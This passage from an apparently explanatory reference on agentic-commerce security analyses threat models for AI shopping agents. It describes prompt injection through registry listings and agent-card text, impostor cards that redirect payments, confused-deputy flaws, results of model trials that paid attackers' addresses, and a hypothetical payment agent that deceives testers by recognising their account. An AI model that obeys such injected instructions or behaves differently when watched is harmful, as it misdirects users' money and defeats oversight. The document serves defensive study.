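The figure of 16 is less certain than it looks. Two outside annotators agreed, after settling one disagreement, that all 16 were valid and distinct threats. But they were not asked to check whether the second language model had overlooked a match, and the researchers reviewed only the matches that model had found. STRIDE-GPT also received the study's own description of AP2's life cycle and security properties, and a single run per architecture cannot show how much the results vary. The comparison supports the claim that the catalogue covers more threats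 than a single automated method did. A team of experienced people might still find threats missing from both.

### Looking at layers instead of parties

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed security in agentic commerce in *SoK*, dividing the system into layers such as reasoning, tools, custody of funds, settlement and compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a failure in the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second's own defences. They identified 12 such paths from 142 academic papers, protocol documents and reports. They grouped threats under five headings: the agent's integrity, authorisation of transactions, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance.

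This approach helps identify harms that occur even when every party stays within its permissions. If thousands of travel agents use similar models and read the same false report of an airline strike, they may all rebook at once and drive up fares. Each agent stays within its customer's limit, so checks on individual purchases would not stop them. Mao and colleagues describe the equivalent in financial markets and conclude that the defences must work at the level of the market, for instance by halting trading.

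The survey also discusses evaluators, which AP2 lacks. Some blockchain marketplaces hold a payment in escrow until an evaluator, a third agent, decides whether the seller has delivered. A seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly operate it. Louck's scheme would count the evaluator as another service agent, although the evaluator is supposed to be independent of the others.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the 12 paths is uneven. For colluding evaluators, the two works they list as direct support are a marketplace's protocol and a proposed standard based on it, neither of which records an attack. The survey concentrates on blockchain and API payments and covers little about traditional payment systems, so it is less useful for an ordinary card charge of $540.

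### Who is assumed to be honest

Even studies of the same protocol make different assumptions about whom to trust. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) assumes that the shopping agent is honest but can be deceived by a merchant's text. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pay with stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the value of a currency. It treats nearly everyone who handles the payment after the user has signed as untrusted.

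| Source | Assumed honest or sound | Possible attackers | What an analyst may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The trusted surface and the code that verifies mandates | Every language model and agent, including the user's own | A false approval screen, a dishonest registry or sabotaged verification code |
| *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* | The verifier in front of the merchant | Anyone who reuses or redirects a mandate | A compromised verifier, or false text that led to a valid mandate |
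| Louck and colleagues (September 2026) | The user, shopping agent, credential provider and payment processor | Merchants, through the text they write | Fraud by the user or by a payment firm |
| You and colleagues | The payer's key, the token's code and the component that prepares the mandate for signing | The agent, merchant, payment intermediaries and anyone else who obtains the signature | An agent misled before signing, or a merchant who never delivers |
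| Mao and colleagues | No fixed list of honest parties | An attacker in any layer | Which party should have made a missing check |

AP2's assumption about agents is the most cautious of these, but the specification does not apply it consistently. If a user has approved a purchase in advance, a manipulated shopping agent might try to use that approval for several orders. AP2's first listed safeguard is that the agent's unpredictable part must avoid signing overlapping orders. This relies on the component that the specification calls a potential attacker behaving well. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping orders, but the specification does not require them to.

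*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* is unusual in covering malfunctioning agents as well as malicious ones. A badly configured agent that keeps retrying a payment can submit the same mandate several times, which has the same effect as a deliberate attack. A fraud team that looks only for malicious intent might dismiss the duplicate payments as a technical fault, even though the traveller would still be charged for them.

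Changing which party is assumed honest can also change who appears responsible for the same flaw. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an earlier study of AP2, considered a malicious user who induces an agent to reveal another customer's payment details. The September study by Louck and colleagues instead assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant. In both cases, the agent can reveal the details because nothing ties its request to the right customer. But a bank that watches only for suspicious customers would watch the wrong party in the second case.

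You et al. found a weakness by treating the facilitator, a company that submits the signed payment to a blockchain, as untrusted. They sampled 26,653 completed payments in one widely used stablecoin and found that 98.7% followed a route in which anyone holding the signature could have submitted the payment. The money still goes to the recipient the payer signed for on that route. But the usual form of authorisation does not identify the order, so a merchant checking the blockchain could accept the payment for a different order at the same price. A study that assumed an honest facilitator would have had little reason to count payments on this route.

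Several models share some blind spots, so comparing their assumptions about honesty will not reveal them. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) observes that earlier work, including the studies by Aviv and colleagues and by Louck and colleagues, treats the payee as a merchant's identifier or takes the recipient from the merchant's own payment request. But a crypto wallet pays an address, so even when the traveller approves the right hotel at the right price, somebody must still establish that the address belongs to that hotel.

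## How trust passes through the orchestrator to remote parties

On the Chicago trip, a payment address can pass from a stranger to the payment service without anyone confirming whose it is. In the purchase described earlier, the payment agent sent the address in a reply. Suppose instead that the agent's publisher, the person or firm that wrote its listing, put the address in the listing.

The publisher uploads the listing to the registry, which checks the file's format and stores it. When the orchestrator searches for a payment agent, the listing enters the model's context with the other results. The model chooses the listed agent and writes a request to pay $540 to the address in the listing. The payment service confirms that the request comes from an agent with permission to spend the traveller's money and that the amount is below $600, then makes the payment.

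Every check in this sequence worked, but the address started as a stranger's claim in the registry and reached the payment service as an instruction from an agent with the traveller's authority. The payment service cannot determine where the agent got it. The traveller chose the orchestrator, the company behind the orchestrator chose the registry, and the registry accepted the publisher. The publisher decides where the traveller's money goes, although nobody assessed it as a recipient of that money.

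Transitive trust means relying on a party one has never assessed because a trusted party passed along its content. Louck considers it the critical weakness of current platforms, where the orchestrator accepts content from service agents and the platform without cryptographically verifying its integrity.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends drawing two graphs of such a system: one showing who holds authority and who gave it to them, and one showing where content came from and where it can go. For the payment address, authority runs from the traveller through the orchestrator to the payment service, while content runs from the publisher through the registry to the orchestrator. The two paths meet in the payment request. Checking authority alone would miss the fraud because the agent is properly authorised,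 so the system must also check whether the source of the address was entitled to supply it.

### Reliance without trust

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) dispute the common assumption that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. They object to any account of trust in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Under such an account, A cannot limit its trust to the parties it has chosen.

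*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) develops the argument by separating trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But she need not trust Carol, because trust involves accepting a risk and Alice may be able to check the result. For example, Bob might issue a security certificate for Alice's software based on tests that Carol ran. If the tests are public and Alice has the skill, she can run them herself.

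Christianson models trust as a rule that applies to a particular subject:

A trusts B about X: if A believes that B says X, then A believes X.

In commerce, it matters what a party is trusted about. For example, an orchestrator can reasonably trust a registry about which agents have registered without trusting it about who owns a bank account.

Christianson then tries to prove that trust is transitive and shows where the proof fails. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, knows that Bob trusts Carol, and hears Carol say X. Bob would believe X if he had heard it. Alice trusts Bob's judgement, so it seems she should believe X too. The mistake is to assume that Carol would have said the same thing to Bob, or meant the same by it. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup of Bob's secret key and asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob takes this to mean that Carol has destroyed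 the key. Alice is deceived, although Bob was right to trust Carol and told Alice nothing.

A payment agent could deceive a traveller in a similar way. Suppose the registry's staff test the agent with small purchases and the money always arrives. If the agent recognises the staff's account, it can give them the correct payment address and give travellers a fraudulent one. The staff then have good reason to trust the agent, but a traveller cannot safely rely on their test results.

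Some reliance on strangers is unavoidable, since an agent would be of little use to a traveller who wanted to investigate every company behind a booking. Department store shoppers also depend on suppliers they have never heard of, and usually accept this because the store will refund them. Christianson allows the same reasoning when an insurer has agreed to bear the loss. However, the orchestrator cannot check the publisher's claim about the payment address, and the registry has not promised to compensate anyone.

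Asking another agent for a second opinion may not help much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) found that when another subagent contradicted a risky response, orchestrators still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average.

### Encrypted connections and relays

Most connections in a purchase use TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. The server presents a certificate that links its domain name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two computers then agree on session keys, which stop outsiders from reading or altering the data in transit. The orchestrator can therefore verify that it has reached the registry and that the listing arrived as the registry sent it, but not who wrote the listing or whether somebody changed it beforehand. Louck points out that mutual TLS, in which the client also proves its identity, has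 the same limitation.

*Weaving a Web of Trust*, an early paper on trust online, opens with a customer who pays her rent through her bank's website. The bank encrypts the whole conversation, but an employee still has to decide whether to transfer the money.

TLS also protects only one connection at a time. Suppose the listing passes through five relays: a marketplace, a registry that copies the marketplace's listings, a search index, a cache of recent results and a gateway at the company that runs the orchestrator. Each relay decrypts the listing and sends it on over a new connection. An attacker who compromises a component gains its permissions, as Aviv and colleagues note, and a relay can generally rewrite what it passes on.

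Suppose also that each relay has a 2% chance of being compromised, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or 9.6%.

If each of the five relays has a 2% risk of compromise, the chain's risk is almost 10%, because an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. *Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, describes a trust graph as equal in security to its weakest link, which would put the risk at only 2%. The higher figure assumes that the relays' risks are independent. If all five share a cloud account that can be opened with one stolen password, the risk could be close to 2%, but the attacker would then control the entire chain.

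The publisher can remove the relays from this calculation by signing the listing. If a relay changes the address, the signature no longer matches and the orchestrator can reject the listing. The remaining risks are that the publisher is dishonest or that somebody has stolen its private key. Suppose the chance of the first is 2% and the chance of the second is 1%. Signing then reduces the risk from 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, for the five relays and the publisher at 2% each, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 3.0%.

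This improvement requires the orchestrator to get the publisher's public key from a source the relays do not control. If the registry supplies both the listing and the key, an attacker who controls the registry can replace both. Christianson describes how the problem spreads in a hierarchy of certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for public keys, where a client may have to trust every authority to learn a stranger's key. A signature also does not stop a relay from withholding a listing or serving an old one with an address the publisher no longer uses.

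Christianson also discusses a case very similar to the payment address. A telecommunications company posts account numbers for online payments on a public notice board, and an attacker wants to substitute her own. The company can prevent this by signing the board's contents. Christianson acknowledges in a footnote that the signature would show only that these are the numbers the company tried to post, which may not be the correct ones.

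Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker has the signing key. They built a chain of four agents and replaced the reviewer with a compromised routine that forged approvals. When the routine also had the key, checking signatures stopped none of the unsafe actions, while a separate check against a written policy stopped all of them. They ran this comparison once, on 60 tasks, and derived the policy from the same labels they used for scoring. A hand-written policy that did not use the labels also stopped every unsafe action in a related test. For the trip, such a policy would state which accounts may receive the booking agent's money.

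Requiring more than one signature can make a successful attack less likely. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, define the "authority cut" as the smallest number of independent signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim accepted. The authority cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three signers. Suppose the publisher, the registry and the hotel's bank can all sign a statement about who owns the account, and each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%.

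Signatures help less with the risk that comes from reading text by many publishers. If the model reads listings from ten publishers, and each has an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, there is an 18.3% chance that the context contains text from at least one dishonest publisher, even if all ten signed their listings correctly.

### The confused deputy

A dishonest publisher can write an address but has no permission to spend the traveller's money. The orchestrator supplies that permission. Security researchers call a program in the orchestrator's position a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

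Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to overwrite that file, although the customer did not, and the billing information was lost.

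Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which it was using for which file. The code for writing the output was correct until the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. The system also used separate mechanisms to tell the compiler which file to write to and to permit it to write there. The orchestrator's payment has the same weakness, because the publisher names the account, the traveller gives permission to pay, and nothing ties that permission to the account.

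Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities. This made the system more complicated, and some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify something and permit its use. The customer would have passed the compiler a capability for an output file, and could not have passed one for the billing records without already having access to them. The equivalent for the trip would be permission to pay $540 to one particular hotel account instead of permission to spend up to $600 anywhere, though somebody would still have to specify the right account.

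*DelegateGuard* (2026), a study of capabilities for AI agents, proves that if an agent may send data to a recipient whose incoming data outsiders can observe, a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak. With such a monitor, an orchestrator allowed to send the hotel a guest's name could also send a passport number.

Researchers disagree on what makes an AI agent a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when the agent has a permission that its user lacks. Its example is an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The payment address case does not fit this definition, because the traveller is allowed to make the payment and the publisher is not the agent's user. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers it: "The agent is authorized;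 the use is not intended." A check on the user's permissions would stop the salary request but let the $540 go to the wrong account.

Language models make the deputy's problem harder. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that its authority may come through several people, firms and other agents, and that the hostile request is inside a document or a tool's reply. The customer at Tymshare typed the file name where the compiler expected one, whereas a publisher can put an address, and a reason to use it, anywhere in a description.

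David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with attacks on databases. Developers can make a database treat a customer's entry as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent protection because it reads instructions and data as one text. Developers can make the model less likely to obey instructions in a seller's description by labeling the description as data or training the model to prioritize the user's instructions, but the model may still obey them. David C therefore calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, as they could with an ordinary confused deputy.

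David C also favours a simple rule: when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is hard to apply to shopping, because an orchestrator has to read strangers' offers to spend the traveller's money. Under a strict version of the rule, it would lose the ability to pay as soon as it opened the first listing, so a separate component would have to make the payment and get the address from a more trustworthy source.

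### Structural and semantic attacks

Some attacks on a purchase do not require a confused model at all. Louck separates these from the others with two definitions:

- An attack is structural if, for every language model the platform might use, there is a way for a rogue service, an observer or a client sending simultaneous requests to carry it out with probability 1.
- An attack is semantic if its probability of success depends on the language model.

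Under the first definition, the attacker can choose the best conditions. This matters for the simultaneous requests described earlier, which succeed every time only if the attacker controls the timing. The two definitions also leave a gap, because an attack that succeeded 30% of the time with every model, and could never do better, would be neither structural nor semantic.

Louck sorts the flaws by root cause. Five of the six classes are structural, and one further finding combines flaws from three of them.

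| Root cause | Structural flaws | What could happen on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepts registry content without verifying its integrity | 3 | A false listing reaches the orchestrator |
| The software accepts a payment destination without linking it to a verified identity | 3 | The $540 goes to an account that does not belong to the seller |
| The software sends a credential where others can read it | 4 | Someone with access to a log takes over the orchestrator's session |
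| The software checks and updates payment data in separate steps | 9 | Two requests use the same payment authorisation |
| The software authenticates callers but does not enforce what they may do | 13 | An agent obtains payment details meant for the payment processor |
| A chain of the first three causes | 1 | A false listing, a stolen credential and a false address lead to one theft |
| A language model follows a manipulative description | No separate count, because success depends on the model | The orchestrator pays an address because the listing told it to |

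The counts add up to 33, but they don't measure how common or costly each problem is. Louck found the flaws first and then grouped them, so another set of platforms might need different classes. Some flaws also fit their class poorly. The second class includes a bug in uAgents that needs no attacker. It changes an agent's wallet when the agent restarts, which makes money sent to the first address inaccessible. The fourth class includes a missing limit on request size, which has little to do with the order of checks and updates.

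### Three conditions for a loss

For an attack that begins with a false listing, the probability of a loss is a product:

P(loss) = P(content accepted) × P(model acts on it) × P(payment passes the remaining checks)

The second probability is conditional on the software accepting the content, and the third on the model also acting on it. Louck separates the first two when measuring the effect of false listings. The third depends on the payment service, the bank and any rules in the orchestrator's software.

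Suppose the software accepts every listing, the model follows a false address in 10% of cases and the payment service accepts any account. The probability of a loss is 1 × 0.10 × 1, or 10%. Replacing the model with one that follows the false address in 1% of cases reduces the probability to 1%. Keeping the original model but blocking 95% of payments to unfamiliar accounts reduces it to 0.5%. A check that stops every attack reduces it to zero, wherever the check comes in the sequence.

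Experiments by Zhu and colleagues show how far the second and third factors can differ. When the proof of authorisation was invalid, two models still requested a protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The software that guarded the tool rejected all of these requests because its rules exclude invalid proofs. Counting a model's bad decisions can therefore greatly overstate the losses. In a separate test, a false claim with a valid proof from a compromised signer got past the software.

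The factors can also affect each other. If a stronger check on listings makes the model more confident in those that pass, the first probability falls while the second rises. Zhu and colleagues found some evidence for this in 24 tasks. Two models chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when a false claim was presented as coming from an authenticated party with delegated authority, and the increase was similar for true claims. In a later experiment that presented only a verified identity, there was no consistent increase, and one model acted much less often. Authority may therefore have mattered more than identity in the first experiment.

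### When a better model can help

Louck argues that better language models cannot remove a structural flaw. The argument is convincing when no model takes part in the decision. CoralOS, for example, can hire an agent from another server. Its code gets a payment address from that server and passes it directly to escrow, which holds the money for the recipient. No model examines the address, so the second factor in the product is 1 whichever model the orchestrator uses. A more careful model might have chosen a different agent, but that would not help if an attacker had taken over a server with a good reputation. Better models also don't help when someone copies a credential from a log or reuses a payment authorisation.

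Louck's opening example, the business trip mentioned earlier, is different because the theft depends on the model's response. A listing for a payment agent gives the attacker's address, and the model uses it. Louck introduces this as one of the 33 structural flaws and says that it involves no model error, but then reports that some models detected the attack and refused. By Louck's definitions, the delivery of the listing is structural but the theft is semantic. Louck later separates the two, placing delivery in the first class and the model's response in the sixth. The 100% success rate for this flaw therefore means that the false listing always reached the orchestrator, not that the money always went to the attacker.

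A better model can help a great deal against this kind of attack, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Even for a model that refused in all 180 of Louck's trials, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate extends to 2%. An attacker can also keep rewriting a listing until some model accepts it.

Whether an attack counts as structural also depends on the platform's settings. Louck applies the definition to each of the three platforms as shipped, and none includes an allowlist, a list of the only accounts that the orchestrator's software may pay. Louck acknowledges that an allowlist would add protection. If the attacker's account is not on it, the payment fails even if the model is completely deceived or no model was involved. An attack that succeeds every time on a default installation could therefore always fail on one with an allowlist.

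A company that pays the same forty suppliers every month could maintain such a list fairly easily. The traveller may book this Chicago hotel only once, so somebody has to add its account shortly before the payment. If the software copies that account from the registry's listing, the listing's publisher again decides where the money goes.

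## Finding a service through registries and agent cards

An orchestrator has to find out who sells trips before it can ask for prices, so it reads text from strangers early in the purchase. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft in the internet standards process, calls this stage discovery. Discovery can happen before a task, when software reads a local file or fetches data from a known address at start-up, or during the task, when the agent needs something and queries a source. A developer who writes a provider into a file has time to investigate it first. On the Chicago trip, discovery happens during the task, so nobody investigates the sellers unless the software does.

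### From the search to the choice

For the trip, discovery takes six steps:

1. The orchestrator's model writes a search for a booking agent, and its software sends the search to a registry.
2. The registry returns matching entries. An entry may contain a whole agent card or point to one on the provider's own site, where A2A reserves a fixed path for it.
3. The software reads each card as structured data and checks that the required fields are present.
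4. The software copies the free text from the cards into the model's context, next to the traveller's request.
5. The model compares the cards and chooses one.
6. The software takes the service address from the chosen card and sends the first message there.

A2A standardises the agent card and its path, but not the registry. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes company catalogues and public marketplaces, and says that the protocol defines no standard interface for them. In September 2026 Ghumare still listed a standard registry as missing from A2A. Each registry operator therefore decides which providers to admit and what to check, so a developer has to find out how much assurance a listing in a particular registry gives.

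The choice in step 5 depends largely on the providers' written descriptions. Ghumare points out that A2A gives a skill a name, tags and examples but no agreed meaning, so either a model has to match tasks to agents or the developer has to write a routing table. A provider with a well-written description can therefore win work even when a competitor sells better trips.

### What a card contains

Version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields for an agent card, eight of them required. The last column of the table follows *We Have All the Cards* in separating fields that hold natural language from the rest.

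| Field | Required | What a travel agency would enter | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | The agent's name | Yes |
| Description | Yes | What the agent sells | Yes |
| Skills | Yes | For each skill, an identifier, name, description and tags, and perhaps sample requests | Yes |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | The addresses that accept messages, and the message formats | No |
| Version | Yes | The agent's release number | No |
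| Capabilities | Yes | Optional protocol features, such as streamed updates | No |
| Default input modes and default output modes (two fields) | Yes | The types of content the agent accepts and returns | No |
| Provider | No | The organisation behind the agent | Yes |
| Security schemes and security requirements (two fields) | No | How a caller must authenticate | No |
| Signatures | No | One or more digital signatures on the card | No |
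| Documentation address and icon address (two fields) | No | Links to a manual and a logo | No |

The provider fills in everything on its agent card. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares the agent card to a business card, because any program can claim to be the payment processor on its agent card, just as anyone can claim to be a doctor on a business card.

False free text and false addresses in agent cards cause different problems. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates a prompt injection placed in a card's free text. Ghumare describes an attack that Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted card and changes only the service address. The model makes a sensible choice based on the copied text, but the software then sends the traveller's details to the impostor in step 6. Training the model to resist manipulation would not help, because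 the text contains none.

*We Have All the Cards* reports that, in a controlled test, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar used altered agent cards to redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address.

### Two registry answers without signatures

CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents have registries of their own, and Louck found that both accept a registry's answer without verifying it.

CoralOS downloads agent definitions from a marketplace but neither checks a signature on the response nor compares it with a known hash. A definition includes a description, a longer introduction and default settings, and whoever controls the response can write all three. Louck set up an HTTPS server that imitated the marketplace and reports that every attempt to deliver false definitions succeeded. The live tests used version 1.3.0, and Louck found the same code in version 1.4.0.

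The flaw in uAgents arises when a sender already knows which agent it wants and asks the Almanac, a central registry run by Fetch.ai, for that agent's current network address. The resolver, the code that does the lookup, uses the returned addresses without checking a signature or confirming that they belong to that agent. Louck installed the real uAgents package, pointed its resolver at a false Almanac and looked up a victim agent. The package then sent a payment message containing a made-up credential to Louck's server. A false answer can also name a machine inside the sender's own network, causing the sender to contact an internal service that outsiders can't reach.

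No language model reads the address that the Almanac returns, so the uAgents flaw works equally well with any model.

The two flaws need different signatures. The CoralOS marketplace would have to sign its answers, which would still leave users dependent on its honesty. An agent in uAgents has its own keys, so it could sign its address. A sender that already knew the agent's identity could then check the address without relying on the Almanac.

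Louck notified both projects on 6 July 2026 and was still waiting for their responses when the study came out later that month. Newer versions may behave differently.

### What the attacker needs first

Both tests began with the attacker already answering in the registry's place. Getting there is easier for some attackers than for others.

Louck mentions hijacking the registry's domain name through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, or through BGP, the system that routes traffic between networks. Over HTTPS, the false server must also present a valid certificate for the registry's name, or an ordinary client will refuse the connection. Louck did not need such a certificate in the uAgents test, because the resolver was set to use the false Almanac from the start.

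An attacker who controls the registry's DNS records can often obtain a certificate for its domain, because certification authorities commonly issue one to anyone who can place a requested record in the domain's DNS. An attacker who diverts only traffic from the traveller's network usually cannot, because the authority still reaches the real server. New certificates also tend to appear in public logs, where the registry's operator may notice one it did not request. A hijack is possible, but it takes more work and is more likely to be noticed than Louck's description suggests.

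The operator of a hostile registry needs none of this, because they already own the domain and hold a valid certificate. An intruder who takes over the server can use both.

The easiest attack is to register like any other provider and write a misleading description, as a dishonest travel agency might. This doesn't require tampering with the registry. Someone who controls the registry can change every listing or remove competitors, while the agency controls only its own listing, but that may be enough if the model chooses it.

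### Whether a model acts on a false entry

Louck separately tested how often models act on a false marketplace entry. Eight models from five developers each read three versions of an entry written to make them use an attacker's payment address. The versions presented the change as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Louck ran each version 20 times per model at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The 1,440 trials cost $0.72 in total. A simple program scored an attack as successful only if the model selected the attacker's address, so quoting the address while refusing did not count.

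| Model | Developer | Trials in which the model chose the attacker's address | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
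| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0% | 0–2% |

The differences between models are large enough to be credible despite most doubts about the method, but the intervals are probably too narrow. They were calculated as if a model's 180 trials were independent, although all of them used the same three texts, and a fourth text might have produced a different result. At temperature 0, the twenty repetitions of each text may also be nearly identical.

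Two of Louck's published figures are inconsistent. Louck reports that the three versions of the entry succeeded in 48% to 56% of trials, but the models' results in the table average about 47%. Each model had the same number of trials, so that average should equal the overall success rate, which cannot be lower than the rate for every version. The error is too small to change the ranking of the models.

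Louck concludes that alignment training, not size, explains resistance, because the small Claude 3 Haiku always resisted and the larger GPT-4o often did not. The results show that a small model can resist, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, since the models also differ in age, training data and design, and Louck did not vary the training of any one model. Oddly, Llama chose the attacker's address in 10% of trials at temperature 0, 20% at 0.3 and none at 0.7.

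The models that avoided the theft did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as prompt injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the false address without comment, and GPT-4o, when it refused, gave no reason. An explicit warning is the most useful response for a shopping agent, because the company that runs the agent can then report the listing. A bare refusal leaves the traveller without a booking or an explanation. All the entries in the test were malicious, so the study doesn't show how often these models would reject an honest seller who had changed banks.

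These percentages are the second factor in the product formula for losses. If the attacker controls the CoralOS marketplace and the payment software accepts any account, the probability of a loss is 1 × 0.68 × 1, or 68%, with GPT-4o and 10% with Llama. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the estimate is zero.

The first factor is 1 only because the attacker already controls the registry. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the traveller's overall risk with GPT-4o is 0.068%. But a takeover would expose everyone who uses the marketplace at once, so its operator should worry more than it would from that figure alone.

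The tested models include GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3, which all date from 2024 and had been followed by newer generations from their developers by late 2026. A company therefore cannot use the table to judge how exposed its current orchestrator is. However, two of the three most vulnerable models were among the cheapest in the test, so companies cannot assume that a model they chose for its price is resistant.

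### Picking the genuine card out of eleven

A model that recognises a strange payment instruction may still be unable to recognise an impostor agent. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 to pick out a genuine agent card from among ten altered copies. The cards were for travel, healthcare and finance. The models failed in about 82% of trials on average, and Grok 4 did best.

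Choosing one of the eleven cards at random would fail in 10 out of 11 cases, or 91%, so the models did only a little better than chance. This is probably because the text gave them little information to choose by, and a person with the same cards might not do much better. The useful remedy is evidence from outside the text, such as a signature verifiable with the provider's key.

### What a signature on a card adds

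The current version of A2A allows such evidence, in the form of signed agent cards, but doesn't require it. Accounts differ on whether the protocol already offers it. Li and colleagues recommend verifiable cards for a future secure version, while *We Have All the Cards* lists signatures among the card's existing fields. Ghumare writes that version 0.3 added the signature field and version 1.0 settled the rules for producing and checking signatures. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide for companies that operate A2A systems, the specification allows publishers to sign cards and recommends that clients verify any signature present.

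Because signatures are optional, an unsigned card is valid, and software may never check the signature on a signed one. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes signing and verification as separate settings that developers must each switch on. A relay that alters a signed card can also delete the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards will accept the altered card. To prevent this, the client needs a record of which providers sign their cards and must reject any unsigned cards from them.

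Before signing a card, the publisher converts it to a canonical form with fixed ordering and spacing, a step that an ordinary message doesn't need. Two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash. The verifier repeats the conversion before checking the signature.

The signature on an agent card names the public key that verifies it and can include an address for downloading that key. An impostor could give the address of their own key, so the client needs a rule about whose keys it accepts, such as only those on the provider's known domain. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that the operator must decide which algorithms to allow and what happens when somebody revokes a key or a card.

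A registry can make verification harder by shortening the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version with five fields (name, description, supported interfaces, version and skills) and no field for the signature. Even with a separate copy of the signature, software could not verify it against the shortened card, because the provider signed the full card. The orchestrator would have to fetch the full card from the provider.

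A dishonest publisher can correctly sign a card that contains a false description. *We Have All the Cards* also considers an attacker who takes over an honest company's domain and replaces its card, which the researchers regard as more severe because the attacker inherits customers' trust in the company. A signature would expose the replacement unless the company keeps its signing key on the same server as the card, in which case the attacker can sign the new card too.

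A card can also mislead by omission. Li and colleagues placed an agent with hidden functions in a group of otherwise honest agents, and its card declared only the harmless functions. The system never detected the mismatch in any of the three fields they tested, and its score on ordinary travel tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682. Detecting the mismatch would have required comparing the agent's behaviour with its card while the agent worked.

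### Cards on the public internet

Controlled tests don't show how many deceptive cards an orchestrator is likely to encounter. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales probed 36.1 million registered domains from Common Crawl's March 2026 web index and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

Two people read all 310 cards and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 and disagreed only about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After they discussed these, the totals were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent. Its description mixed ordinary advertising with a claim that the agent should be the top recommendation for a certain kind of request.

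That falls far short of stealing a payment, and one case is too few to estimate how common malicious cards are. The labels also concern only the text, so a fraudulent travel agency with a modest, well-written card would count as benign.

The census probably missed many cards. It counted only those with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, and that version was frozen in March 2026. As Ghumare explains, earlier cards gave a single service address where version 1.0 expects a list of interfaces, so an agent that had not yet migrated could fail the test. A probe of registered domains would also tend to miss agents in private registries, and most of the growing use inside companies that the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes. The 310 cards therefore describe the open web at an early stage. A payment registry that handles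 real money may attract much worse entries than the census found.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

*We Have All the Cards* sorts card manipulations into ten types by the attacker's goal. The examples from the Chicago trip are original to this reference.

| Aim | Type | What it could look like on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice | Indirect injection | The description contains an instruction to the orchestrator |
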